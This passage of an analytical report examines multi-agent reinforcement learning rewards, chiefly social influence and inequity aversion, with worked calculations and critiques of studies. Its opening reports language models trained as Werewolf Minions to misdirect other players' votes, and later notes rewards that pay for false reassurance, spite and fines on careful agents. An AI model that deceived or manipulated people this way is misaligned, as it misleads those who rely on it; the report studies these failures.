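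All five models that Zhang and colleagues tested got better at this. Between the first and last 20 training steps, the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48.0 per cent with DeepSeek-7B as the Minion and by 16.5 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 4 to 6 per cent with the other three. In four separate runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of votes for the chosen target rose by 7.0 to 26.3 per cent.

This is manipulation in Ward's sense, with the Minion's behaviour before training as the comparison case. The other players lost more games because the trained Minion changed their votes. The result is weaker evidence about Jaques and colleagues' reward, because Zhang and colleagues explicitly rewarded misdirection, which the rules of the game require of a Minion. The other players were also fixed models that could not learn to distrust the Minion, so the experiment removed the safeguard that the free-listener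 argument depends on.

Zhang and colleagues use the name "social influence" for the rewards of both sides in these games. The villagers' reward depends on whether others follow them in voting a werewolf out, while the werewolves' reward depends on whether villagers suspect one another. Readers can't tell from the name alone which kind of influence a model has learned.

Trying to influence others can also hurt the speaker's own side. Without training the models, Zhang and colleagues instructed those on the villagers' side of Werewolf to plan how their messages would affect other players. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21 to 12 per cent. When it also had to track its beliefs about who the werewolves were, its win rate rose to 34 per cent. The other four models did somewhat better with influence planning alone, but Qwen3-4B's result fits the researchers' explanation that persuasion can amplify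 a mistaken suspicion.

Two further cases come from agents that calculate their moves without any training. One is the video game enemy in the work of Guckelsberger and colleagues, which had a negative weight on the player's empowerment. It kept the dying player alive because a living player gave it more to control. When the researchers lowered the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, it let the player die.

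Shah and colleagues found dominance without any negative weight. They simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each controlled by an agent that tried only to increase its own empowerment. If one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. This is a warning about rewarding control in general, because these agents sought control over their own pendulums and the harm to the other was a side effect.

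None of these agents learned from Jaques and colleagues' reward, and the agents that did learn from it raised their groups' scores. The claim that manipulation earns this reward is therefore based on its formula and on worked examples such as the judge.

### Rewards that take the other agent's payoff into account

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* offers one remedy, a reward that gives help and harm opposite signs. The reward multiplies the running balance of the two agents' effects on each other by how much the agent's current action changes the other's expected return.

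If the other agent has lowered this agent's return by 4 points on balance, an action that lowers the other's return by 2 earns (−4) × (−2) = 8, and one that raises it by 2 earns −8. The reward therefore encourages harmful retaliation. Each act of retaliation also brings the balance closer to zero, which limits how long the punishment lasts. The retaliation is meant to teach the other agent to cooperate, and the trained agents did reach cooperative outcomes in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. But the method assumes that every agent can see the others' rewards, an assumption Jaques and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

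Kölle and colleagues keep the original influence reward as the first of three parts. The second multiplies the influence on a neighbour by the neighbour's reward, and the third measures how much the influence changes the reward the neighbour expects.

The second part can still favour harm. In the passage example, an influencer that steps aside nine times out of ten earns 0.06 bits for stepping aside and 2.42 bits for blocking. If the neighbour eats every apple in the patch it heads for, it gets an average of 9.55 apples when the way is clear and 1.45 when it is blocked. Multiplying bits by apples gives about 0.6 for helping and 3.5 for blocking. Blocking earns about six times as much because the formula includes the apples the neighbour gets but not the eight or so it loses.

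The result depends on the measure of influence. Kölle and colleagues also allow pointwise mutual information, which depends on the action the neighbour actually takes and can be negative. With that measure, the same example gives about 1.3 for helping and 0.6 for blocking.

The third part gives blocking a negative value, as it should, but it relies on the neighbour's expectations. The judge who hears "guilty" for all the guilty defendants and two in seven of the innocent ones expects to be right 60 per cent of the time after "guilty" and 100 per cent of the time after "innocent". A speaker rewarded for raising the judge's expectations would therefore do better to send "innocent" even when the defendant is guilty. With enough experience the judge would learn to discount the message, but until then the speaker would be rewarded for false reassurance.

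*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards speakers for moving listeners' beliefs toward the truth. In a version of the game Among Us, the crew must work out which player is an imposter. After each message, the speaker's reward is the change in how strongly the living crew members suspect the true imposter.

A reward of this kind would favour honesty if applied to the judge. Before any message, the judge's average belief in the true answer is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Truthful messages raise it by 0.42, while the misleading messages that bring convictions in 50 and 60 per cent of cases raise it by at most 0.18 and 0.12. However, somebody has to know the truth during training, which is easy in a game whose program assigns the roles but much harder for advice about a disputed question. The reward also does not distinguish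 between good and bad evidence, so a speaker could earn it by inventing a story that happens to point to the right player.

Ward and colleagues propose having the assistant assume that all users want similar things. Another team's user then becomes a source of information about its own user, and the assistant would lose that information by silencing them. In the vaccine game, this works if the two people's preferences differ by no more than 1/18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making 50 of each type is best for anyone whose preference lies within 1/18 of the midpoint. Two people on opposite sides of the midpoint who differ by no more than 1/18 must both fall in that range, so making 50 of each is best for both. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be false, and that observing others becomes less valuable as the assistant grows more certain of what its own user wants.

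Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether an agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate shared goal. They warn that rewarding only the effect risks influence that is "effective but misaligned". They suggest that deployed systems may also need limits based on truthfulness, consent and users' autonomy, but they did not train a model with such limits.

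## What does an inequity aversion reward pay for?

The influence reward ignores what other agents gain or lose. An inequity aversion reward includes their payoffs, but the sign depends on who is ahead. If another agent has more, the averse agent's reward rises with every point the other loses. The averse agent can therefore gain by stopping others from taking too much, but also by turning down a useful offer or fining an agent that has done nothing wrong.

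### The formula and its two weights

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed the formula to explain why people in economic experiments sometimes share or punish at their own expense. In a group of N players, player i has the utility

U_i = x_i − α/(N − 1) × sum over others j of max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × sum over others j of max(x_i − x_j, 0)

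Here x_i is the player's own payoff, and max(x_j − x_i, 0) is player j's lead, or zero if j is not ahead. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind (disadvantageous inequity) and β the penalty for being ahead (advantageous inequity). If two players have 10 and 6 points, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the poorer player's utility is 6 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the richer player's is 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1, but put no upper limit on α.

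With all other payoffs fixed, each point that player j loses while ahead of player i adds α/(N − 1) to i's reward, and each point that j gains while behind i adds β/(N − 1). The formula uses only payoffs, so a lead that j earned by hard work counts the same as one that j got by cheating.

Learning agents need a reward at every step, and comparing the points of a single step would be misleading, because two equally successful agents seldom eat at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

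smoothed reward now = γλ × smoothed reward one step ago + points earned now

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second setting. If their product is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. At every step, the agent receives the points it has just earned minus the two penalties, which are calculated from smoothed rewards instead of final payoffs. (The last sum in the version Hughes and colleagues printed has a wrong index, which later papers correct.) Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, so each point an agent was behind reduced its reward 100 times as much as each point it was ahead.

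### Refusing an unequal share

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money would accept any offer above zero.

Now suppose a responder with α = 1 is offered 30 of 100 points. Accepting brings 30 points but leaves the responder 40 behind the proposer, for a utility of 30 − 40 = −10. Refusing gives a utility of zero, so the responder gives up 30 points and the proposer loses 70.

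In general, accepting a share s below one half has the utility s − α(1 − 2s). This is negative whenever

s < α/(1 + 2α)

A player who is behind and gives up a point loses 1 + α in reward, 1 for the point itself and α because the gap grows by one. Each point the richer player loses adds α back. Refusing therefore increases the player's reward if it makes the richer player lose more than (1 + α)/α points for each point the player gives up.

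| α | Responder refuses any share below | Loss to the richer player that justifies spending 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | more than 3 |
| 1 | 33% | more than 2 |
| 2 | 40% | more than 1.5 |
| 5 | 45% | more than 1.2 |

The responder never refuses an equal split, however large α gets. If only the penalties counted, the responder would refuse every unequal offer, even 70 out of 100, because refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is equal. The responder accepts the 70 because the money outweighs the penalty for being 40 points ahead, which is always less than 40 when β is below 1.

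### Fining whoever is ahead

In Cleanup and Harvest, a hit from the fining beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. In a hypothetical group of five agents, one is more than 50 points ahead and the other four are level. One of those four, with α = 5, fires at the leader.

The leader's advantage over the shooter shrinks by 49 points. The three bystanders are now 1 point ahead of the shooter, which adds a small penalty for each, and the shot itself costs a point:

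(5/4) × 49 − (5/4) × 3 − 1 = 61.25 − 3.75 − 1 = 56.5

The shooter gains 56.5 in utility. For general α the gain is 11.5α − 1, which is positive for any α above about 0.09. If the shot doesn't change how the leader behaves afterwards, it is an act of spite.

The shooter gains the same amount from fining a leader that stripped a patch bare as from fining one that always left enough apples for the patch to grow back. An agent that wandered about without eating can therefore receive reward for fining one that harvested carefully.

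A lead of 50 points is large for smoothed rewards. With a fading factor of 0.9, the smoothed reward of an agent that ate an apple at every step would never exceed 10. But with the weights that Hughes and colleagues used, a much smaller lead is enough to make the shot worthwhile. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead. The penalty before the shot is (5/4) × 5 = 6.25. After the shot, the leader is 44 points behind the shooter, which contributes (0.05/4) × 44 = 0.55 to the new penalty, and the bystanders' leads contribute 3.75, as in the earlier example. The penalty has dropped by 1.95 to 4.30, so after losing 1 point for the shot, the agent is 0.95 better off.

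The agent therefore gets a higher reward by replacing a gap of 5 points with one of 44. This is the opposite of "inequity aversion" even on the most literal reading, and it happens because the weights are unequal. If both weights were 5, the shot would raise the agent's reward only when the other agent was more than 26 points ahead.

If the former leader has the same weights, it now has a reason to shoot too, because it is far behind everyone else. Firing back at the agent that fined it would gain it about 50. Firing at a bystander would gain it about 51, because the bystander has not lost a point by shooting and so is one point further ahead.

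### Throwing points away

An agent that is ahead of its only partner can close the gap by discarding its own points. Each discarded point lowers its score by 1 and reduces the penalty by β, so discarding raises its utility when β is above 1. With β = 1.5, an agent with 10 points and a partner with 4 has a utility of 10 − 1.5 × 6 = 1. If it discards 6 points, its utility rises to 4, although the partner gains nothing.

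Fehr and Schmidt consider it very implausible that people would destroy their own points just to reduce their lead, and exclude this by requiring β to be below 1. A β between 0.5 and 1 has the more attractive effect of rewarding sharing. Giving the partner a point closes the gap by two, so the agent gains 2β − 1, but it still loses by destroying a point.

The limit does not carry over to smoothed rewards. If an agent ahead of everybody eats another apple, its smoothed reward stays higher for many steps, and it pays a penalty at each of them. With a fading factor of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, these penalties add up to

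β × (1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + …) ≈ 9.2β

The apple is worth 1 point, so the agent gets more reward by leaving it once β exceeds about 0.11. With a fading factor of 0.95, the threshold drops to about 0.06, just above the 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues chose. Leaving the apple may be useful restraint in Harvest, but in Cleanup it wastes the apple unless another agent eats it. Mohamed and colleagues report that Cleanup agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating.

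### Equal poverty

The two penalties are zero whenever all agents have the same amount, whether five agents have 100 apples each or none. Only the reward from the apples themselves makes the first outcome better.

An inequity-averse agent can get a lower reward when everyone has apples than when nobody does. Suppose that in a group of five, an agent with α = 5 and three others have 100 apples each, and the fifth has 200. The agent's reward is 100 − (5/4) × 100 = −25, whereas it would be 0 if nobody had any apples. With the other holdings unchanged, the agent's reward is negative whenever the fifth member has more than 180.

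Fehr and Schmidt describe a market in which inequity aversion could lead a seller to cancel a deal that benefits both sides. Sellers compete by offering a buyer a share of the gains from a trade, the buyer picks an offer, and the chosen seller can then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. If there are two sellers and the chosen one has promised the buyer 80 points out of 100, then with α (the weight on having less than others) equal to 1, completing the deal is worth at most 20 − (1/2) × 60 = −10 to that seller. Withdrawing is worth 0, so the seller does better by withdrawing. An altruistic seller, who values any gain to others, would never withdraw, even though inequity aversion and altruism both sound like reasons to expect kindness.

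### A prisoner who started out behind

In the examples so far, the agents had the same opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, examine games with unequal opportunities. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner's previous conviction adds five years to every sentence that prisoner can receive. The table gives the first prisoner's sentence, then the second's.

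| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1 and 6 years | 3 and 5 years |
| First defects | 0 and 8 years | 2 and 7 years |

Each prisoner saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second also narrows the gap between them from five years to two by defecting. An inequity aversion reward would therefore add 3α to the second prisoner's gain from defecting against a cooperative partner.

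Without the earlier conviction, the same betrayal would put the defector three years ahead and incur a penalty of 3β. The conviction has nothing to do with how either prisoner behaves in the game, yet it turns the penalty for exploitation into a bonus.

The first prisoner is ahead in every outcome, so only β applies to it. Defecting would shorten its sentence by a year but widen the gap by three, so it cooperates if β is above 1/3, and the second prisoner exploits it. The reward then penalizes the first prisoner by 2β for being two years better off than the partner that betrayed it.

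Demir and colleagues write that comparing raw rewards can penalise agents that cooperate fully and give poorer agents a reason to defect. They instead rescale each agent's smoothed reward between its own lowest and highest values so far. On that scale, a prisoner that betrays a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0, whichever of them has the conviction, so the penalty for being ahead falls on the defector again.

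### Envy and guilt

The two penalties reward such different conduct that the separate names envy (for α) and guilt (for β) have stuck. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) writes both words into the formula as labels for the weights. It also rearranges the utility for two players, which makes the reason for the names easier to see:

- when behind: (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff
- when ahead: (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

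Under an inequity aversion reward, an agent gains from the other's losses when it is behind and from the other's gains when it is ahead. Mohamed and colleagues build the same change of sign into one of their training methods. While an agent is behind, the method puts a negative weight on how well the other is doing, so the agent learns to favour moments when the leader does badly.

We would expect an envious agent to go after richer agents and leave poorer ones alone, to give up points to bring a rival down, and to ignore whether the rival deserved its lead. All three behaviours follow from α. The name "inequity aversion" instead suggests an agent that dislikes gaps in either direction and would close them as readily by raising the poor as by lowering the rich. That describes the formula only if β is large enough to matter, and 0.05 hardly is.

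Fehr and Schmidt call their model "self-centered", although the original name also suggests a concern for the whole group. They use that term because players compare themselves with others and ignore gaps between those others. In a group of three, an agent with nothing receives the same penalty whether the other two have 50 points each or 99 and 1.

"Guilt" is a less accurate name than "envy". It fits in that an agent may share its points or hold back from earning more, but people normally feel guilty about something they have done. The prisoner that cooperated and was betrayed has done nothing wrong, yet the formula penalizes it for being ahead.

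The word "inequity" also poses a difficulty, because it normally means an unfair difference, whereas the formula penalises any difference. Fehr and Schmidt give a reason for treating the two as the same in a laboratory, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles at random, so an equal split is a natural standard of fairness. This reasoning is harder to apply in Cleanup, where one agent may have spent the episode cleaning the river while another ate.

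### When punishment earns the name

The best argument for the original name is that fining those who take too much can keep a whole group cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt prove this for a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another.

Suppose four players start with 20 points each. Every point in the fund gives 0.4 points to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on every point it puts in, while the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute 10, each ends up with 26. If one contributes nothing and the others still contribute 10, that player ends up with 32 and the others with 22.

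Now let one contributor have α = 2 and β = 0.6, while the other three players care only about their own points. A player who punishes gives up 0.2 points for every point removed. The inequity-averse player can give up 2.5 points to take 12.5 from the free-rider, leaving both with 19.5.

Without punishing, the averse player's utility is 22 − (2/3) × 10 ≈ 15.3, because it is 10 points behind the free-rider. After punishing, it is only 2.5 points behind each of the two other contributors, and its utility is 19.5 − (2/3) × 5 ≈ 16.2, so it gains by carrying out the threat. A selfish player who foresees this will contribute, because contributing earns it 26 points instead of 19.5, and nobody has to punish.

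With these numbers, one player with α above 1.5 is enough to sustain cooperation in the group, provided that its β is at least 0.6, which makes it willing to contribute. The name "inequity aversion" fits this player's behaviour well, because it contributes its share, punishes only the player who did not, and stops when their payoffs are equal. The same α makes cooperation harder if players cannot punish, because contributors can then catch up with free-riders only by stopping their own contributions.

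Fehr and Schmidt also defend the assumption that people compare themselves with each other player separately. In a rival model, people compare themselves with the group's average, so a contributor below the average could close the gap by punishing anyone, including another contributor. With separate comparisons, the contributor would punish the player who is ahead.

Hughes and colleagues rely on the same mechanism for Harvest. An agent that eats too fast immediately earns more than the others, so an inequity-averse agent has a reason to fine it right away, long before the patch runs out. They report that a single agent averse to being behind could make a group of five harvest sustainably.

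Both arguments depend on the leader being the one who took too much. In the game with the common fund, all players start with the same points and get the same return, so before anyone punishes, a player can get ahead only by contributing less. Fehr and Schmidt predict that if the players' returns differ enough, cooperation will fail even with punishment. In their theoretical argument, Hughes and colleagues assume that defectors receive most of the fines. They expect this because avoiding the agent that punishes may itself lead others to harvest less, and because agents that punish may leave one another alone for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are guesses about how the game will unfold, and neither follows from the reward, which is the same for fining a careful harvester as for fining a greedy one with the same lead.

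## Have inequity-averse agents punished out of spite or refused gains?

Agents trained with an inequity aversion reward have destroyed a richer player's apples without gaining anything and stopped eating apples available to them. The same reward has also kept groups from ruining their own food supply. The outcome depends largely on which of the two penalties applies, how large it is, and whether the agent is also rewarded for its own points.

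### One agent that fined the others

In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues compared agents rewarded only for apples with groups in which some agents were also penalized for being behind. The groups with the penalty ate more apples and ate them later in the episode, so more patches survived. One agent with this penalty in a group of five was enough, because it fined the agents that ate too fast. The penalty for being ahead brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it.

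When the researchers delayed the penalty, so that it reached the averse agent some time after the others had pulled ahead, effective policing no longer developed. This supports their view that the penalty works because it prompts a fine as soon as another agent overeats.

Hughes and colleagues call the policing "grossly inefficient" because the groups lost huge amounts to fines. Each hit took 51 points from the group, so ten hits took more than the 485 points that groups with no added reward term scored in Harvest in the experiments of Jaques and colleagues.

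Whether these fines were punishment or spite depends on whom they hit. Hughes and colleagues assume that defectors are the main targets, but their outcome measures do not show what an agent had done just before it was fined. Those measures were the group's reward, how equally the agents shared it, when the agents ate and, in Cleanup, how much waste they removed.

The apple patches could have survived even if agents fined others indiscriminately, so their survival doesn't show whether agents punished out of spite. An agent that learns to avoid those that fine it also harvests less, so fining greedy and careful agents alike could protect the apples while harming the careful agents. Counting how many fines hit agents that had just stripped a patch would help show whether the punishment was targeted.

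In Cleanup, the penalty for being behind did not help. A fine lowers the reward of an agent in the apple field, but it does not directly make cleaning the river more attractive. The penalty for being ahead helped. When all five agents in a group had it, two of them regularly cleaned. But other agents could easily exploit them, so the method worked only if a large share of the group had the penalty.

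### Destroying a richer player's apples

In Take apples, a smaller game in the same paper, punishment serves no useful purpose. Two players sit in separate rooms, and the player on the left starts with twice as many apples. The player on the right has a button that removes every apple the left player has not yet eaten, but pressing it brings the right player no apples. Agents rewarded only for apples did not press the button, but agents averse to being behind did.

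The left player has taken nothing from the right player and has no button, so there is no bad behaviour to punish or deter. The only reward for pressing comes from the change in the gap.

Suppose the left player starts with 20 apples and the right player with 10, and the inequity aversion formula, applied to their final payoffs, has weights α = 5 for being behind and β = 0.05 for being ahead. If the right player does nothing, its utility is 10 − 5 × 10 = −40. If it presses the button immediately, the left player ends up with nothing and the right player's utility is 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.5. The gap is still 10 apples, but the right player is now ahead and 20 of the 30 apples are gone.

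The formula slightly favours an equal ending. If the right player waits until the left one has eaten 10 apples, both finish with 10 and the right player's utility is 10, only half a point more than if it had destroyed everything the left player had.

An agent loses no points by pressing the button, so pressing it doesn't involve the sacrifice that spite does. An agent that fines another in Harvest does lose a point, but the fine may also change how the target behaves later. Hughes and colleagues therefore found pointless destruction in one game and punishment that loses the punisher points in another, but no single act that was clearly both pointless and a sacrifice.

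They present the result as a success for their model, since they built the game to see whether agents, like people in economic experiments, would make choices that a purely selfish player never would. Two companion games tested the penalty for being ahead. In Give apples, the richer player can add apples to the other room without any loss to itself. In Dictate apples, one player starts with all the apples and can send over whatever it has not yet eaten. Agents averse to being ahead pressed both buttons significantly more often than selfish agents, although pressing the one in Dictate apples could only lose them apples. "Inequity aversion" is a good name for that behaviour, but "envy" would have been a better guide to what the agents did in Take apples.

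### Equality between two losers

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in three repeated games. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect, knowing what both did in the round before. One type of agent learned from a "virtue-equality" reward:

equality reward = 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff)

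This agent earned nothing for the points themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. The equality reward is then

- both cooperate: 1 − 0/6 = 1
- both defect: 1 − 0/4 = 1
- one defects: 1 − 3/5 = 0.4

When the two payoffs are equal, the fraction is zero and both agents get the full reward, however little each has. Hughes and colleagues' formula also counts the agent's own points, so equal high payoffs earn more reward than equal low ones.

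The other two games were the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which both players get their worst payoff if neither cooperates, and the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating gives the highest payoff but only if the partner cooperates too. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. The table gives each player's payoff and the share of runs that ended with both players defecting.

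| Game | Payoff if both cooperate | Payoff if both defect | Two selfish agents both defect | Two equality agents both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 1 | at most 25% | 40% |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 2 | 36% | 48% |

The equality agents did better than the selfish ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but worse in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, 40 per cent of their runs ended with each player getting 1 point instead of a possible 4.

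Shares close to one half are roughly what we would expect from the formula. Two equality agents gain by making the same choice, but neither choice is better than the other, so chance events early in training can decide which one they make. For comparison, a fair coin tossed 100 times usually gives between 40 and 60 heads.

In this report's terms, the reward shows indifference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The "equality" in its name is accurate, since two players with 1 point each are perfectly equal, but "virtue" is harder to defend because the reward is just as high when both players do badly.

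When their partners reliably cooperated, the equality agents still exploited them in 15 to 20 per cent of prisoner's dilemma runs. Partly for this reason, the equality reward produced less equality than the study's other moral rewards, which included one for the pair's total points and one for cooperating.

### What more training could change

Tennant and colleagues traced the exploitation to unfinished learning. When they extended training from 10,000 to 50,000 rounds, the equality agents learned to cooperate fully with cooperative partners. Under their reward formula, exploiting a cooperator earns 0.4 and cooperating with it earns 1, so an agent with enough experience will switch.

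By the same reasoning, however, further training gives two equality agents that defect on each other no reason to change. Each already earns 1, the highest possible reward, and if one started cooperating while the other kept defecting, its reward would fall to 0.4. Tennant and colleagues write in general terms that the equality agent became fully cooperative after longer training, but in their plot captions they claim this only for partners with the other moral rewards.

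The next study by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), suggests that the problem lasts. They trained groups of 16 agents that chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma over 30,000 episodes. The equality agents never learned to cooperate fully, which the researchers attribute to the fact that mutual cooperation and mutual defection earn the same equality reward.

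In groups where half the members were equality agents, those agents cooperated about 40 per cent of the time. Overall cooperation in these groups was similar to that in groups where half the members were rewarded for *inequality*. Where half were rewarded for kindness or for total points, overall cooperation reached about 70 per cent. One good effect of the equality agents was that selfish agents kept cooperating for longer with them than in any other group.

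Adding a second reward can break the tie. In the 2023 experiments, agents whose reward was half equality and half kindness cooperated, as pure kindness agents did, but selfish partners could exploit them just as easily. Mixed agents became more defensive only when equality made up more than 80 per cent of the reward.

### Seven agents in Harvest

Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with Hughes and colleagues' reward in a seven-player version of Harvest. All seven agents were inequity-averse and learned from one another's true rewards. The researchers chose the weights using three trial runs, then trained eight new runs from scratch. The inequity-averse groups ended with an average total of −1,935 points per episode, compared with 211 for learners with no social term.

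Apples only add points, so a negative total must come from the fining beam. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the agents were firing at one another. The average loss equals about 38 hits per episode if the agents ate no apples.

However, the 95 per cent confidence interval is ±4,576 points for the inequity-averse groups, compared with ±2 for the plain learners. The inequity-averse groups' true average could therefore be anywhere from about −6,500 to +2,600, which includes 211. This measure alone cannot show that inequity aversion lowers the expected score.

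The width of the interval does reveal something about the individual runs. With eight runs, an interval of this kind extends 2.365 standard errors to each side of the average, so

standard error = 4,576 / 2.365 ≈ 1,935

This is the same size as the average, as it would be if one run accounted for the entire loss and the other seven ended at zero. That run would total 8 × (−1,935) = −15,480 points, equivalent to about 300 hits per episode. If no run ended above zero, this is the only combination of totals that fits, and small positive totals would change this very little. The poorest agent's score, −771 ± 1,821, follows the same pattern.

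With one disastrous run in eight, the true rate of such fights could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to slightly above 50 per cent.

The other seven runs also appear to have failed, but with less fighting. Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, a kind of average that is close to zero when most agents earn nothing. It was 0.2 ± 0.1 for the inequity-averse groups and 30.1 ± 0.2 for the plain learners. The narrow interval means agents ended up with almost no apples in all eight runs, whether or not they fought. This fits their description of agents that "almost stop harvesting or fire at one another".

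Giving up apples was therefore a much more consistent result than firing. This may be because an agent that eats moves ahead of six others, each of which then has an incentive to fine it. If nobody eats, nobody is ahead and both penalties are zero. Mohamed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

It is also unclear whether inequity aversion caused the disastrous run. A benevolent reward, which rises when the other agents do well, ended at −1,604 ± 4,721 in a version where agents had to estimate one another's rewards. Those numbers are consistent with seven runs at about +390 and one at about −15,600. Firing at others should lower an agent's benevolent reward, so these agents had probably learned badly or misjudged how the others were doing.

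With nine agents, nearly every kind of learner with a social term did very badly in Harvest. Among agents that saw true rewards, the inequity-averse ones fell to −12,818 points and the benevolent ones to −2,268. Large groups with a 50-point beam are evidently hard to train with many kinds of reward, although the inequity-averse agents lost the most.

### Cleanup and the design that shared the work

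In Cleanup, groups with a strong penalty for being ahead harvested nothing in any of the three trial runs. Mohamed and colleagues think seeing the true rewards misled these agents. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning the river, although the cleaner will soon have apples to eat too. The penalty then discourages eating even when the cleaning benefits everyone.

A weak penalty raised the group's total from 248 to 964 points. Changing what the agents compared worked better. In the new design, each agent learns to predict its own rewards and applies that model to what it sees happening to the others. It also estimates what each of them can expect to earn from its current position. A cleaner no longer looks so poor, because the estimate includes apples that have yet to grow.

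The table gives the results for five agents, averaged over eight runs.

| Reward | Group total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| No social term | 248 ± 198 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, new design | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 |
| "Empathetic influence", true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 |

In the new design, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples. The cleaning was fairly even too, with the two lowest earners doing 51 per cent of it, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split. These agents come closest to what the name "inequity aversion" suggests, and they used the same two penalties as the agents that stopped eating.

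But the design works only when agents can see the whole map. When they could see only a 15-by-15 window, groups in the new design earned nothing. Adding the estimate of future earnings to agents that saw true rewards also reduced their harvest to nothing. With a small window, the agents misjudged one another's future earnings and reacted to inequality that did not exist.

"Empathetic influence", the benevolent reward, gave the highest total in the table but left its poorest agent with nothing. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. This reward depends on the others' average outcome, which is the same however they divide the apples, so an agent stuck at the river keeps earning it as long as another agent eats. With seven agents, two ended up with nothing.

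Inequity-averse agents reached a very unequal result in Escape Room, the study's third game. Three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the other two can leave and earn 10 points each. The inequity-averse agents reached the best possible total of 17 in every run, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Tuning had set α to zero, so those three received no penalty for being 11 points behind. When Mohamed and colleagues added a running record of past earnings, the agents shared the job, but the group's total fell by about a quarter.

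### When the reversal appears

The Take apples game is good evidence that agents will act on the penalty for being behind when nothing else is at stake. The effect is much harder to predict in larger games. Hughes and colleagues' agents used fines to sustain the apple supply in Harvest, while Mohamed and colleagues' agents mostly stopped harvesting under the same formula. The two experiments differed in group size, training method and map, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

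The size of α, the penalty for being behind, is one likely factor. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents in the new design had a smaller α, and they kept eating and scored 271 ± 66. In Cleanup groups of three and seven, tuning removed α from the agents that saw true rewards, leaving only β, the penalty for being ahead, at 0.03. Good results from these agents are not evidence that α helps, although "inequity aversion" covers both penalties.

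Unequal starting positions can also cause problems. Demir and colleagues trained agents with unequal opportunities and found that cooperation emerged faster with their rescaled rewards than with raw ones.

A fairness reward does not have to encourage harm to whoever is ahead. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the agents' expected future rewards in a kind of average that gives extra weight to the poorer agent. In one version, with equal weights for two agents, the utility is

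1 / (0.5 / own reward + 0.5 / other's reward)

If an agent expects 6 points and its partner 10, the agent's utility is 7.5. Reducing the partner's reward to 6 would make the two rewards equal but lower the agent's utility to 6. Raising the agent's own reward to 10 would increase its utility to 10. As long as both rewards are positive, the agent never gains from the partner's loss alone. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with this kind of reward earned more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared rewards more equally.

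## When people reject unequal shares, is it fairness or spite?

Researchers who study people use "inequity aversion" to explain why someone would turn down money to stop another person from getting more. If people do this out of spite, the name was already misleading when it was applied to a reward term.

### What responders refuse

In a typical ultimatum game, proposers most often offer half of the money, and responders usually refuse offers below 30 per cent, according to *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*. The usual interpretation is that these responders are fair-minded and give up money to enforce a norm of equal sharing.

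Responders who refuse an unequal offer in the Ultimatum Game may be objecting to unfairness, but they could also want to get back at a stingy proposer, dislike having less, enjoy the proposer's loss, or just be angry. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* points out that responders refuse less often when they believe a computer made the offer, so it matters to them whether a person made it. Yet they still refuse many unequal offers from a computer, although nobody would receive the larger share. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) takes this as a sign that people dislike a poor share partly for reasons unrelated to other people.

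Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not settle the matter, because a spiteful person can have the same utility as an inequity-averse one. For someone who is behind, the formula amounts to (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff. Dividing by 1 + α changes none of the person's choices and gives

own payoff − α/(1 + α) × other's payoff

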